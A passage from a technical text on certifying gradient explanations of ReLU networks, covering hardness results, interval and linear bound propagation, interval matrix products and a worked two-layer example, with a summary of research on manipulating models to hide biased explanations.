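The gradient problem takes almost the same form if one rescales each slope from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] and collects the number 1, the vector t and the slopes into a single vector y. The objective becomes ¼yᵀMy, where the matrix M depends only on the weights. This objective is linear in each variable separately, so some maximum has every variable at −1 or +1, and both problems reduce to choosing signs. Once the slopes are chosen, the best t is easy to find, but there are still 2ᵐ patterns of slopes to compare.

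The gradient problem resembles MAXCUT, which is NP-hard. The resemblance alone does not prove that the gradient problem is hard too, because special cases of hard problems can be easy. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) proves that finding the largest l1 norm of the gradient for one hidden layer with free slopes is MAXSNP-hard. Unless P = NP, then, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the answer to within an arbitrarily small relative error.

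The same paper shows that a semidefinite relaxation overestimates the maximum by at most a factor of Grothendieck's constant, which is below 1.783. The gradient problem is closely related to computing a particular matrix norm, and earlier work showed that approximating this norm within a smaller factor is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true.

These results concern the norm of the whole gradient, whereas a gradient-range certificate bounds the derivative for each feature separately. With two hidden layers, the problem is also hard for a single feature. The derivative for one feature has the form pᵀAs, where p and s are the slopes in the two layers and A is a matrix of weight products. This is the previous objective with t replaced by p, whose entries lie in [0, 1] instead of [−1, 1]. Any number in [−1, 1] is the difference of two numbers in [0, 1], so doubling the number of neurons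 in the first layer and giving half of them the opposite weights turns any one-hidden-layer norm problem into a single-feature problem with two hidden layers.

All of this concerns the worst case over possible weights. A particular trained network may be much easier to certify, especially if most of its neurons are not uncertain.

### Free slopes and real slopes in the worked example

Latorre and colleagues leave out most of the forward pass and keep only a lower and an upper limit on each neuron's slope, which they obtain from limits on the neuron's input. For a ReLU, the slope is 1 if the neuron is certainly on, 0 if it is certainly off, and anything in [0, 1] if it could be either.

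At half-width 0.6 around (1, 0.1), x₁ runs from 0.4 to 1.6 and x₂ from −0.5 to 0.7. All four neurons are uncertain. With free slopes, the problem is to find the extremes of

∂f/∂x₁ = p₁(s₁ + s₂) + p₂(s₂ − s₁) and ∂f/∂x₂ = p₁(s₁ + s₂) − p₂(s₂ − s₁).

Checking the 16 patterns of zeros and ones is enough. Both derivatives reach 2 when every slope is 1. The first falls to −1 when p₁ = 0, p₂ = 1, s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0, and the second falls to −1 when p₁ = 0, p₂ = 1, s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 1. The free-slope range is therefore [−1, 2] for both features.

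Away from the kinks, only seven of the 16 patterns occur in the box.

| (p₁, p₂) | (s₁, s₂) | An input with this pattern | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.1) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, −0.1) | (2, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.45, 0.1) | (0, 2) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.45, −0.1) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.6) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.42, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
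| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.42, −0.48) | (0, 0) |

Both exact gradient ranges are [0, 2]. The two patterns that produced −1 are missing from the table for different reasons.

For x₁, the pattern needs p₁ = 0 and s₁ = 1. If the first neuron of layer 1 is off, then a₁ = 0, and the first neuron of layer 2 receives a₁ − a₂ = −a₂. With p₂ = 1 this is negative, so s₁ must be 0 and no input can produce the pattern.

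For x₂, the pattern requires p₁ = 0 and s₂ = 1. This occurs only when x₂ is below −0.5, just outside the box. At (0.5, −0.7), for example, the gradient is (1, −1).

At one point on the edge of the box, (0.5, −0.5), x₁ + x₂ and a₁ + a₂ − 1 are both zero. The slope constraints allow p₁ = 0 and s₂ = 1 there, so the quadratic problem on the closed box has a minimum of −1 for x₂. The range [0, 2] contains the gradient values wherever the gradient exists, as well as the values that standard software returns at the kinks, which are (0, 0) at this point. A slightly smaller half-width, such as 0.599, removes the discrepancy.

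If x₁ is an applicant's income and a higher score favours the applicant, the exact lower bound of 0 proves that a small rise in income never counts against anyone in the box. The free-slope range can't prove this because it extends down to −1. Tightening it requires more information about which slopes occur together. A better optimiser would not help, because −1 is the true minimum of the free-slope problem.

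For example, we could add the constraint s₁ ≤ p₁, which lets the first neuron of layer 2 be on only if the first neuron of layer 1 is on. The minimum for x₁ then rises to 0, the exact value, if every slope must be 0 or 1, but only to −¼ if the slopes can take any value in [0, 1]. The minimum of −¼ occurs at p₁ = s₁ = ½, p₂ = 1 and s₂ = 0. Once a constraint links the slopes, the extremes may not occur at zeros and ones, so the equation d(d − 1) = 0 is no longer redundant.

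It is less clear how much precision free slopes lose on real networks. Chen, Magron and colleagues applied their version, with slopes tied to the input, to Raghunathan and colleagues' digit classifier, which has 500 hidden neurons. With perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, they certified the predictions for about 68% of test digits, compared with 65% for the earlier free-slope method. Both figures come from relaxations of the quadratic problem, so the gain may not be due to the slope constraints alone. The classifier was also trained with a penalty on large free-slope bounds, which would tend to leave less room for improvement than in an ordinary network.

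## How are intervals passed forwards and then backwards through the network?

The fastest way to bound the gradient is to drop almost all the constraints of the quadratic problem. Interval propagation keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each number in the calculation, and uses them to compute the limits for the next number. Wicker and colleagues run it forwards to find which slopes each neuron can have, then backwards to turn those slopes into limits on the gradient. One backward run covers every feature, whereas the exact problem needs two optimisations for each feature.

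### The forward run

The forward run comes from work on certifying predictions. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its midpoint m and its radius r, which is half its width. If the values z entering a layer have midpoints m and radii r, then u = Wz + b has

midpoints Wm + b and radii |W|r,

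where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values appear because each input can move in whichever direction pushes u furthest, so the contributions to the radius always add up. The ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the lower and upper limits of u gives correct limits on the neuron's value.

In the worked example at half-width 0.4, the forward run gives these limits on the input to each ReLU.

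| Neuron | Computed limits | True range | Computed slope | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first | [0.3, 1.9] | [0.3, 1.9] | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1, second | [0.1, 1.7] | [0.1, 1.7] | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 2, first | [−1.4, 1.8] | [−0.6, 1.0] | 0 to 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Layer 2, second | [−0.6, 2.6] | [0.2, 1.8] | 0 to 1 | 1 |

The signs of a neuron's computed limits determine its computed slope, which is the interval [0, 1] if the neuron is uncertain. Treating a limit of exactly zero as uncertain ensures that the interval also includes whatever slope the software returns at the kink.

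Other activation functions need more care. Wicker and colleagues assume that the activation function is monotone, which is enough to bound the neuron's value. But the backward run also needs bounds on the slope, and the slope of a monotone function can rise and fall within an interval. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), has slope 0.25 at u = 0 and about 0.105 at both −2 and 2. The printed formulas appear to take the slope at the two ends of the interval. For [−2, 2], both bounds would then be about 0.105, which excludes the slope at 0 and would make the certificate unsound. The error is worse with tanh, whose slope is about 0.07 at both ends and 1 in the middle.

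Both of these slopes peak at zero and fall on either side, so the correct lower limit is the smaller of the slopes at the interval's two ends. The correct upper limit is the peak slope if the interval contains zero, and the larger of the two end slopes otherwise. In their appendix, Wicker and colleagues suggest splitting a non-monotone activation function at its turning points and bounding each piece, and the same method works for the slope. The ReLU and softplus need no correction because their slopes never decrease.

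The method also requires every layer to be a linear map plus constants, followed by an activation function. Wicker and colleagues therefore exclude pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring values, and batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values. This seems stricter than necessary, because average pooling is linear and batch normalisation uses fixed constants after training, so one can absorb both into the weights.

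### The backward run

The backward pass starts from the fixed output weights c if the explained quantity is a score. If it is a loss, the pass starts from an interval, because the scores vary over the box.

The usual loss for several classes is the cross-entropy, −log p for the correct class, where the softmax turns the scores y into probabilities p. Its derivative with respect to score i is pᵢ − tᵢ, with tᵢ = 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so it is enough to bound pᵢ. Dividing the softmax formula through by exp(yᵢ) gives

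pᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(yⱼ − yᵢ)), summing over every class j other than i.

This is smallest when score i is at its lower limit and every other score is at its upper limit. Using L and U for the limits,

pᵢᴸ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(yⱼᵁ − yᵢᴸ)) and pᵢᵁ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(yⱼᴸ − yᵢᵁ)).

This step is easy to get wrong. In Wicker and colleagues' notation, the derivative is evaluated once with all scores at their lower limits and once with all scores at their upper limits. If there are two classes whose scores both lie in [0, 1], each probability is ½ in both evaluations, so the computed range has no width, but the true range is 0.27 to 0.73. Sosnin and colleagues, a team that includes Wicker, combine the limits correctly, but their printed sum also includes class i, at two different values of its own score. The resulting limits are sound but loose. In the two-class case they are 0.18 and 1.36, even though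 a probability cannot exceed 1.

The probabilities add up to 1, so the derivatives for the different classes add up to 0, but even the correct limits lose this constraint because they bound each derivative separately. In the two-class case, the derivatives lie in [−0.73, −0.27] and [0.27, 0.73]. A neuron that feeds both scores with weight 1 has a gradient of exactly 0, but adding the intervals gives [−0.46, 0.46]. Sosnin and colleagues report that interval limits are particularly loose for multi-class cross-entropy, and that their guarantees are weaker there than for regression or two-class classification.

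From the starting derivative, each layer takes two steps.

1. **hₖ = dₖ ⊙ gₖ.** For each neuron, multiply the slope interval by the gradient interval. The limits are the smallest and largest of the four products of their ends. A neuron that is on leaves the gradient interval unchanged, one that is off replaces it with 0, and an uncertain one stretches it just far enough to include 0.
2. **gₖ₋₁ = Wₖᵀhₖ.** As in the forward run, the midpoints are Wₖᵀ times the midpoints of hₖ, and the radii are |Wₖᵀ| times its radii.

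At the start of each step, every true slope and gradient lies in its interval. The step then computes new intervals that contain every result those values can produce, so the final intervals contain the true gradient ranges.

The backward formulas in Wicker and colleagues differ from these in three ways. They assign the largest product to the lower limit and the smallest to the upper limit. One of their four products multiplies the two limits of the same gradient, so the product of the two upper limits is missing. They also multiply a vector element by element with a matrix, instead of summing over the neurons of the later layer as the chain rule requires. The recursion in Sosnin and colleagues is correct and agrees with the steps above.

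In the worked example, the explained quantity is the score and the backward run starts at (1, 1). At half-width 0.4 both slopes in layer 2 are uncertain, so both entries of h₂ are [0, 1]. The derivative with respect to a₁ is their sum, [0, 2], and the derivative with respect to a₂ is the second minus the first, [−1, 1]. Both neurons of layer 1 are on, so these intervals pass through unchanged. The limits for the inputs are

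∂f/∂x₁: [0, 2] + [−1, 1] = [−1, 3],

∂f/∂x₂: [0, 2] − [−1, 1] = [−1, 3].

The true ranges are [2, 2] and [0, 2].

When the logistic loss replaces the score, the forward run bounds f between 0 and 4.4, and the derivative of the loss with respect to f between −0.5 and −0.01. The backward run then bounds the gradient of the loss within [−1.5, 0.5] for both features, while the true ranges are about [−0.90, −0.11] and [−0.90, 0].

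Working with midpoints and radii takes two matrix products per layer, instead of the four needed to work directly with the lower and upper limits, so Gowal and colleagues count the forward run as equivalent to two ordinary forward passes. The backward run also needs two products per layer, which gives Wicker and colleagues' total of four passes. Computing the gradient at a single input already takes one pass in each direction, so the limits require only about twice as much computation as the explanation itself.

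### Where the precision goes

Limits of [−1, 3] prove very little. The vector in this box farthest from the original gradient (2, 2) is (−1, −1), a mean squared change of 9. The true worst case is 2, so a threshold of 3 is safe, but the method can't certify it. The box also contains (0, 2), the attacker's target from the earlier example, so the method can't rule out a targeted attack with that aim. The backward run returns the same limits when all four slopes are uncertain, as they would be for an input box covering the whole plane. At half-width 0.4, the forward run correctly fixes two neurons, but this doesn't tighten the final limits.

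The forward and backward runs both contribute to the looseness, and replacing either run with an exact calculation helps separate their contributions. In the table, an exact forward run identifies which individual neurons are really uncertain. An exact backward run finds the true extremes of the gradient when each slope varies freely within its interval.

| Forward run | Backward run | ∂f/∂x₁ | ∂f/∂x₂ | Worst mean squared change |
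|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Intervals | [−1, 3] | [−1, 3] | 9 |
| Intervals | Exact | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | 4 |
| Exact | Intervals | [1, 3] | [0, 2] | 2.5 |
| Exact | Exact | [2, 2] | [0, 2] | 2 |

Here the forward run introduces more error than the backward run. It wrongly marks the second neuron of layer 2 as uncertain. Correcting that mistake is enough to certify the threshold of 3, but improving only the backward run is not.

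Both errors occur because the intervals don't record when two quantities depend on the same variable. In the forward run, x₂ should cancel out of a₁ + a₂ − 1, which contains it through both a₁ and a₂, but the method counts its contribution to the radius twice. In the backward run, s₁ reaches x₁ along two paths with opposite signs and should cancel, but the method adds the two contributions.

In matrix terms, two layers without an uncertain neuron between them act as the single matrix W₂W₁, and the exact radii are |W₂W₁|r. Interval propagation computes |W₂||W₁|r. In the example,

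W₂W₁ = (0 2; 2 0), but |W₂||W₁| = (2 2; 2 2),

where the semicolon separates the rows. The computed radii for layer 2 are therefore 1.6 instead of 0.8. The backward run uses the transposes of the same matrices and doubles its radii in the same way.

One remedy is to multiply the matrices together before computing bounds. Gowal and colleagues do this at the end of a classifier by merging the last layer with the property they want to prove. This works only where no uncertain neuron lies between the two matrices.

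The error grows with depth. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) analyse this growth, traditionally called the wrapping effect, in *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*. Each layer rotates or bends the set of possible values, and interval propagation then encloses the result in a new axis-aligned box. They consider purely linear networks whose layers are random orthogonal maps (rotations and reflections), with n neurons per layer and inputs between −1 and 1. The smallest box around the true outputs has a radius of about √(2n/π), regardless of the number of layers. After k layers, interval propagation gives a radius of roughly that number to the power k. For 100 neurons and three layers, interval propagation gives a radius of about 500, while the smallest box has a radius of about 8.

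These figures are only a guide, because a trained ReLU network is not a stack of random rotations. Gowal and colleagues found that networks trained against interval bounds adapt until the bounds become tight, so the same method can be nearly useless on one network and quite precise on another.

For a score, the backward run starts with intervals of zero width, and only uncertain neurons widen them. If the forward run fixes the state of every neuron, the result is the exact gradient. In the example, this happens for half-widths below 0.05, though the true gradient stays constant up to 0.1. Between those values, the computed limits on the gradient are [1, 3] and [0, 2], because the forward run's intervals include a crease that the box does not reach.

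At half-width 0.6 the final limits are again [−1, 3] for both features, even though the neurons of layer 1 are now uncertain too. The backward run multiplies [0, 2] and [−1, 1] by the slope interval [0, 1] of these neurons, which changes neither interval because both already contain 0. A better forward run wouldn't help, since all four neurons do switch somewhere in the box. The true range is [0, 2] and the free-slope range is [−1, 2], so the excess from 2 to 3 at the top comes from the interval arithmetic of the backward run, and the excess from 0 to −1 at the bottom comes from the free slopes.

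### Perturbed weights

So far only the input has varied, but someone who controls the model can change the weights instead. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) does this by fine-tuning trained image classifiers on the ordinary classification loss plus λ times a penalty on the explanations. One version of the penalty is the mean squared distance between each explanation and a fixed mask, such as the frame of the image. Another reduces the importance of the pixels that originally mattered most. A third swaps the explanations for two classes, so that the map for "elephant" highlights a fire engine in the same picture.

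On three standard ImageNet networks, the manipulation lowered top-1 accuracy by about 2 percentage points and top-5 accuracy by about 1 point. It altered explanations across the whole validation set, whereas an input attack works on one image at a time. Heo and colleagues also trained an income classifier whose explanations gave high importance to race and sex, then produced a version with essentially the same accuracy whose explanations no longer did so. A regulator who saw only the second version could not tell from its explanations that it was biased.

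They optimised against two other explanation methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM. They used plain gradients only to check whether the effect carried over, because the gradient maps were too noisy to train on. A certificate for the input gradient would not directly apply to layer-wise relevance propagation or Grad-CAM.

To cover attacks of this kind, Wicker and colleagues let each weight W range over

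[W − γ|W|, W + γ|W|].

The allowed change in a weight is proportional to the weight's size, so the same γ can be used for layers of different scales, and a weight of zero stays at zero. The certificate bounds the gradient at a given input for every network whose weights lie in these intervals.

That is a narrower guarantee than the regulator in the story needs. Heo and colleagues set no limit on how far the weights may move, and Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that there is always some network outside the certified range that corrupts the explanation. In their tests on medical images, γ was 0.025. A certificate around a submitted model shows that any original with a very different explanation must have had at least one weight outside the intervals, but not that the submitted model is honest. Such a certificate seems most useful for small changes made after an audit, such as rounding the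 weights to save memory.

When the weights vary, both passes multiply intervals by intervals, so the rule with radii |W|r no longer applies. In the forward pass, the first layer multiplies uncertain weights by a known input, but from the second layer on the activations are uncertain too. In the backward pass, Wₖᵀ and hₖ are both intervals. Each weight also appears once in each pass, and the method treats the two appearances as unrelated, which loses more precision.

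### Multiplying two interval matrices

Let A and B be matrices whose entries vary within intervals. Write A_μ and B_μ for their midpoints and A_r and B_r for their radii. Wicker and colleagues use the rule that every possible product AB lies within

|A_μ|B_r + A_r|B_μ| + A_rB_r

of A_μB_μ, entry by entry.

The proof is short. Write A = A_μ + E and B = B_μ + F, where no entry of E or F is larger in absolute value than the corresponding radius. Then

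AB − A_μB_μ = A_μF + EB_μ + EF.

By the triangle inequality, the absolute values of the three terms on the right are at most |A_μ|B_r, A_r|B_μ| and A_rB_r, which add up to the stated radius.

Wicker and colleagues wrongly remark that the rule is exact except when one interval is centred at zero and the other is not. For [1, 3] times [1, 3], both midpoints are 2 and both radii are 1, so the rule gives 4 ± (2 + 2 + 1), or [−1, 9], but the true product is [1, 9]. The rule is exact in the case they exclude. For example, it gives 0 ± (0 + 2 + 1), or [−3, 3], for [−1, 1] times [1, 3], which is correct.

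Comparing the rule with the four products of the ends shows when it fails. For two intervals with midpoints a and b and radii α and β, one of the limits is always exact. The other is too wide by

2 × min(αβ, α|b|, β|a|).

The rule is therefore exact only if one of the intervals has zero width or is centred at zero. *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic* (Rump, 1999) proves that the computed radius is at most 1.5 times the true one, for single numbers and for matrices. The radius reaches this bound when both intervals have an endpoint at zero. *Efficient implementation of interval matrix multiplication* (Nguyen, 2010) gives the example of [0, 2] times [0, 4], for which the rule produces [−4, 8] instead of [0, 8].

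The slope interval of an uncertain ReLU also has zero as an endpoint, so the midpoint-radius rule is a poor choice for multiplying slopes by gradients. In the worked example at half-width 0.6, it would turn [0, 1] times [0, 2] into [−1, 2] and widen the final limits to [−2, 3]. Wicker and colleagues use the four products of the endpoints for that step and keep the midpoint-radius rule for products that involve weights, which it widens only slightly. By Rump's theorem, if one factor varies by at most a fraction γ of its midpoint, the radius is too large by a factor of at most 1 + γ/(1 + γ). For γ = 0.025, the excess is at most about 2.4% per product. So the remark about exactness is false in general but nearly true for the weights in their experiments.

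The more precise alternative takes the smallest and largest of four products for each pair of entries before summing. Wicker and colleagues avoid it during training because minimum and maximum operations make optimisation harder for standard software. A maximum passes a training signal back through only one of the four products, and which one can change abruptly. They also avoid it because it is slower. Multiplying two 256-by-256 matrices involves nearly 17 million pairs of entries, each needing its own minimum and maximum, whereas the midpoint-radius rule uses ordinary matrix products, for which computers have highly optimised routines.

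Nguyen counts four ordinary products for the rule, including A_μB_μ twice. The computer rounds one copy down and the other up so that the limits hold despite rounding errors. Sosnin and colleagues likewise say that bounding gradients with uncertain weights takes four times as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass, about double what it takes when only the input varies.

Nguyen's rule, one of several better rules built from ordinary matrix products, uses nine products and lowers the worst-case factor from 1.5 to 1.18. It is exact when no interval in one of the matrices contains both positive and negative numbers, and it then needs only eight products. Perturbed weights always meet this condition when γ is below 1, because a change of less than 100% cannot reverse a weight's sign. An exact product therefore takes about twice as much computation as the midpoint-radius rule.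 With γ at 0.025, it would remove only a small error, so the midpoint-radius rule still seems the sensible choice for training.

The worked example shows how much the result depends on γ. The input stays at (1, 0.1), the eight weights of the two hidden layers vary, and the biases and output weights are fixed. The first neuron of layer 2 normally receives 0.2, but it can receive as little as 0.2 − 4.2γ, which is still positive at γ = 0.025. At this γ, the forward run proves that all four neurons stay on, and the backward run gives the interval [1.85, 2.15] for the derivative with respect to each feature. Each weight appears only once in the formula for either derivative, so nothing can cancel and these bounds are exact.

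Above γ = 0.048, that neuron can switch off. At γ = 0.1, even with exact products of intervals, the computed limits on the derivatives are [0.59, 3.63] for x₁ and [−0.40, 2.64] for x₂. The true derivative with respect to x₁ stays between 1.40 and 2.64. The extra width again comes mostly from s₁, which reaches x₁ along two paths of opposite sign. Those paths still cancel almost completely when the weights vary by 10%, but intervals cannot represent the cancellation.

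## How do linear bounds on the gradient improve on intervals?

An interval gives the range of a number but not how that number depends on others. Linear bound propagation bounds each number above and below by linear functions of earlier numbers. If a variable affects a result along two paths with opposite signs, its contributions cancel before the method computes a maximum. Missed cancellations caused most of the looseness in the worked example, so linear bounds remove much of it, but they require more computation.

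### Linear bounds on the forward pass

A layer's weighted sums are already linear, so only the uncertain ReLUs need approximating. If the computed limits on a neuron's input u are uᴸ < 0 < uᵁ, then

κu ≤ ReLU(u) ≤ uᵁ(u − uᴸ)/(uᵁ − uᴸ)

for any κ between 0 and 1. The upper bound is the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower bound is a line through the kink.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a widely applicable verification program combines these lines. To find an upper limit on some quantity:

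1. Write the quantity as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons.
2. Replace each neuron that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight by its lower line.
3. Each neuron's input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons. Substitute that sum and collect terms.
4. Repeat until only the network's input x remains.

This leaves a linear function A·x + b. Its maximum over a box of half-width ε around x̄ is A·x̄ + b + ε‖A‖₁. The cancellation happens in step 3, when terms containing the same neuron combine.

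The line for a neuron depends on the limits on that neuron's input, so the program must run the procedure for every neuron in turn, starting with the earliest layers. According to Sosnin and colleagues, the computation for m layers of n neurons each grows as m²n³, compared with mn² for intervals.

In the worked example at half-width 0.4, both neurons of layer 1 are on, so no approximation is necessary. The input to the last neuron is

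a₁ + a₂ − 1 = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1,

which lies in [0.2, 1.8]. Linear bounds therefore prove that this neuron is on, whereas intervals gave [−0.6, 2.6] and left it uncertain. The input to the other neuron of layer 2 is 2x₂, so the method also recognises that no neuron switches at half-widths below 0.1. Intervals could only prove this below 0.05.

At half-width 0.6 the neurons of layer 1 are uncertain too. The input x₁ + x₂ lies in [−0.1, 2.3] and x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.3, 2.1]. For the upper limit on a₁ + a₂ − 1, the upper lines give

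(2.3/2.4)(x₁ + x₂ + 0.1) + (2.1/2.4)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.3) − 1 ≈ 1.83x₁ + 0.08x₂ − 0.64,

which is at most 2.35. With κ = 1, the lower lines give 2x₁ − 1, which is at least −0.2. The true range is [−0.2, 2.2], and intervals give [−1, 3.4]. The improvement is large, but it doesn't change the neuron's status, because the neuron really does switch somewhere in this box.

### Carrying the bounds into the backward pass

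The backward pass also consists of weighted sums, with a multiplication by a slope at each neuron. Let J₁ = s₁ + s₂ and J₂ = s₂ − s₁ be the derivatives of f with respect to a₁ and a₂. At half-width 0.4, p₁, p₂ and s₂ are all 1, and only s₁ varies. Keeping the formulas instead of their ranges gives

∂f/∂x₁ = J₁ + J₂ = (s₁ + s₂) + (s₂ − s₁) = 2s₂ = 2,

∂f/∂x₂ = J₁ − J₂ = 2s₁, which lies in [0, 2].

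These are the exact gradient ranges. Reducing J₁ and J₂ to the intervals [1, 2] and [0, 1] first would give [1, 3] for x₁. The linear method remains exact at every half-width below 0.45, at which the second neuron of layer 1 becomes uncertain.

An early method, Fast-Lip, bounded the derivatives of a ReLU network one layer at a time. According to *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018), its bounds loosen quickly as networks get deeper. The paper proposed a way to keep more of the formula.

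Suppose the backward pass multiplies a gradient J by an uncertain neuron's slope and by a weight w. If the computed lower limit on J is at least 0, the best slope for an upper limit is 1 when w is positive and 0 when w is negative, and RecurJac fixes the slope at that value. It can then merge the weight matrices on either side of the neuron, which leaves the same problem with one layer fewer, and repeat the step on the shallower network. If J can take either sign, the best slope is unknown, and RecurJac uses only the upper and lower limits on J.

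The recursion multiplies the computation time by at most the number of layers. On a ten-layer classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, it took 10.5 seconds on one processor core, compared with 2.4 for Fast-Lip, but some of its limits on the size of the gradient were up to a hundred times smaller. Zhang and colleagues also tried working from the first layer towards the last. This sometimes gave slightly tighter limits, but took hours on the same network because it needs a separate recursion for every input feature instead of every output. An explanation usually concerns one output and many features, so it makes sense to start from the output.

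Their method also covers max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values. The identity

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b)

turns a maximum of two numbers into ReLUs, and larger groups can be handled in pairs.

In one experiment, they trained digit classifiers with 2 to 10 layers, using a leaky ReLU with slope 0.3 for negative inputs. For each of 500 images of the digit 1, they found the largest region around the image in which at least one derivative provably keeps its sign, so the derivatives can't all be zero at once. With two layers, this region was the entire input space, and it shrank steadily as they added layers. They interpret this as a property of deeper networks, but bounds that get looser with depth would produce the same pattern.

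### The tightest lines for a gradient times a slope

RecurJac loses the formula for J exactly where its sign is uncertain. Shi and colleagues found that linear bounds can continue through these neurons as well. Let J lie in [L, U] and let the slope d be any number in [0, 1]. The product dJ then lies between 0 and J, so

min(J, 0) ≤ dJ ≤ max(J, 0).

If J is never negative, this is 0 ≤ dJ ≤ J, which is already linear. If J is never positive, it is J ≤ dJ ≤ 0. In the remaining case, L < 0 < U, the upper limit max(J, 0) is simply the ReLU of J, and the line from the forward pass applies again. The lower limit is the same shape turned upside down. This gives

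L(U − J)/(U − L) ≤ dJ ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L).

These are the tightest possible straight-line bounds. Any valid upper line must be at least 0 at J = L, where the slope could be 0, and at least U at J = U, where the slope could be 1. The upper line given earlier equals these values, so every other valid upper line lies above it between the ends. The same argument works for the lower line.

In this case RecurJac amounts to bounding dJ between two flat lines, L and U, which are U − L apart everywhere. The vertical gap between the sloping lines averages half of that as J runs from L to U. More importantly, the sloping lines are still functions of J, so J's formula can be combined with other terms later.

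RecurJac also uses flat lines for some neurons that are certainly on, where dJ equals J. Suppose we had only the interval limits from the forward run in the worked example at half-width 0.4, which leave s₂ uncertain. Then J₂ = s₂ − s₁ can take either sign, and flat lines give [−1, 3] for the derivative with respect to x₁. Keeping the formula instead gives 2s₂, which lies in [0, 2].

At half-width 0.6 all four neurons are uncertain, so the sloping lines have something to do. The calculation has three steps.

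1. Since s₁ and s₂ lie in [0, 1], J₁ lies in [0, 2] and J₂ lies in [−1, 1].
2. J₁ is never negative, so 0 ≤ p₁J₁ ≤ J₁. J₂ can take either sign, so (J₂ − 1)/2 ≤ p₂J₂ ≤ (J₂ + 1)/2.
3. Substitute these bounds into the two derivatives, then write J₁ and J₂ in terms of s₁ and s₂.

For x₁, the upper limit is

p₁J₁ + p₂J₂ ≤ J₁ + (J₂ + 1)/2 = ½s₁ + 1½s₂ + ½ ≤ 2.5,

and the lower limit is

p₁J₁ + p₂J₂ ≥ (J₂ − 1)/2 = (s₂ − s₁ − 1)/2 ≥ −1.

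For x₂, the sign of p₂J₂ is reversed:

p₁J₁ − p₂J₂ ≤ J₁ − (J₂ − 1)/2 = 1½s₁ + ½s₂ + ½ ≤ 2.5,

p₁J₁ − p₂J₂ ≥ −(J₂ + 1)/2 = −(s₂ − s₁ + 1)/2 ≥ −1.

The linear bounds give [−1, 2.5], compared with [−1, 3] for intervals. RecurJac's flat lines also give [−1, 3]. The exact answer with free slopes is [−1, 2]. The remaining excess of 0.5 comes from J₂. The sum J₁ + J₂ is largest when s₁ = s₂ = 1. At that point J₂ = 0, so the true value of p₂J₂ is 0, but its upper line is at ½.

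In this example, the tighter upper limit does little to help certify the explanation. The vector in the box farthest from the original gradient (2, 2) is still (−1, −1), so the worst mean squared change is still 9. The lower limit can't improve because these lines still let the slopes vary freely, and −1 is the true minimum when they do.

Linear bounds can bound any weighted sum of derivatives directly, an advantage that the separate ranges don't show. At half-width 0.6, the difference between the two derivatives is 2p₂J₂, and the lines above place it in [−2, 2], which is exact. Subtracting the separate ranges would give [−3.5, 3.5]. Bounding the difference directly also settles the ranking example that the box could not, ReLU(2x₁ + x₂). Its gradient is (2s, s), so the difference between the components is s. Since s is never negative, the difference and both derivatives are never negative,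 so x₁ never ranks below x₂.

Current software makes such questions easy to ask. Li and colleagues represent a function as a computation graph, in which each node is an elementary operation such as an addition or a ReLU. To bound derivatives, the program works backward from the output and attaches a gradient node to each operation, as automatic differentiation does. The extended graph computes the derivatives, and the program can bound them in the same way as any other output. A user could add a node for the difference between two derivatives and bound that too.

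### Measured results on image classifiers

In 2022, Shi and colleagues tested their linear bounds by computing local Lipschitz constants, not explanation certificates. When the size of an input change is measured by the largest change in any single feature, the local Lipschitz constant is the maximum over the box of ‖∇f‖₁, the sum of the absolute derivatives. If there are several classes, it is the largest of these maxima.

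The absolute value needs a line of its own. For J in [L, U],

|J| ≤ |L| + (|U| − |L|)(J − L)/(U − L).

In the worked example at half-width 0.6, each derivative J lies in [−1, 2.5], so its absolute value is at most (3J + 10)/7. Adding the bounds for the two derivatives gives 3/7 times their sum, plus 20/7. The p₂J₂ terms cancel in that sum, leaving 2p₁J₁, which is at most 4. The sum of the absolute values is therefore at most 32/7.

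| Method at half-width 0.6 | Limits on each derivative | Limit on ‖∇f‖₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−1, 3] | 6 |
| RecurJac's flat lines | [−1, 3] | 6 |
| Sloping lines | [−1, 2.5] | about 4.6 |
| Free slopes, solved exactly | [−1, 2] | 4 |
| True values | [0, 2] | 4 |

Linear bounds improve on intervals more when bounding the gradient's norm than when bounding its separate derivatives. Results for Lipschitz constants may therefore make the method look slightly better at certifying explanations than it is.

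The gains were much larger on real image classifiers. Each figure below is the average limit for the first 100 test images. The simplest method multiplies the norms of each layer's weights and does not use the box. All the networks are convolutional. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of the ImageNet photograph collection.

| Classifier (2022 results) | Product of layer norms | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
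|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 |
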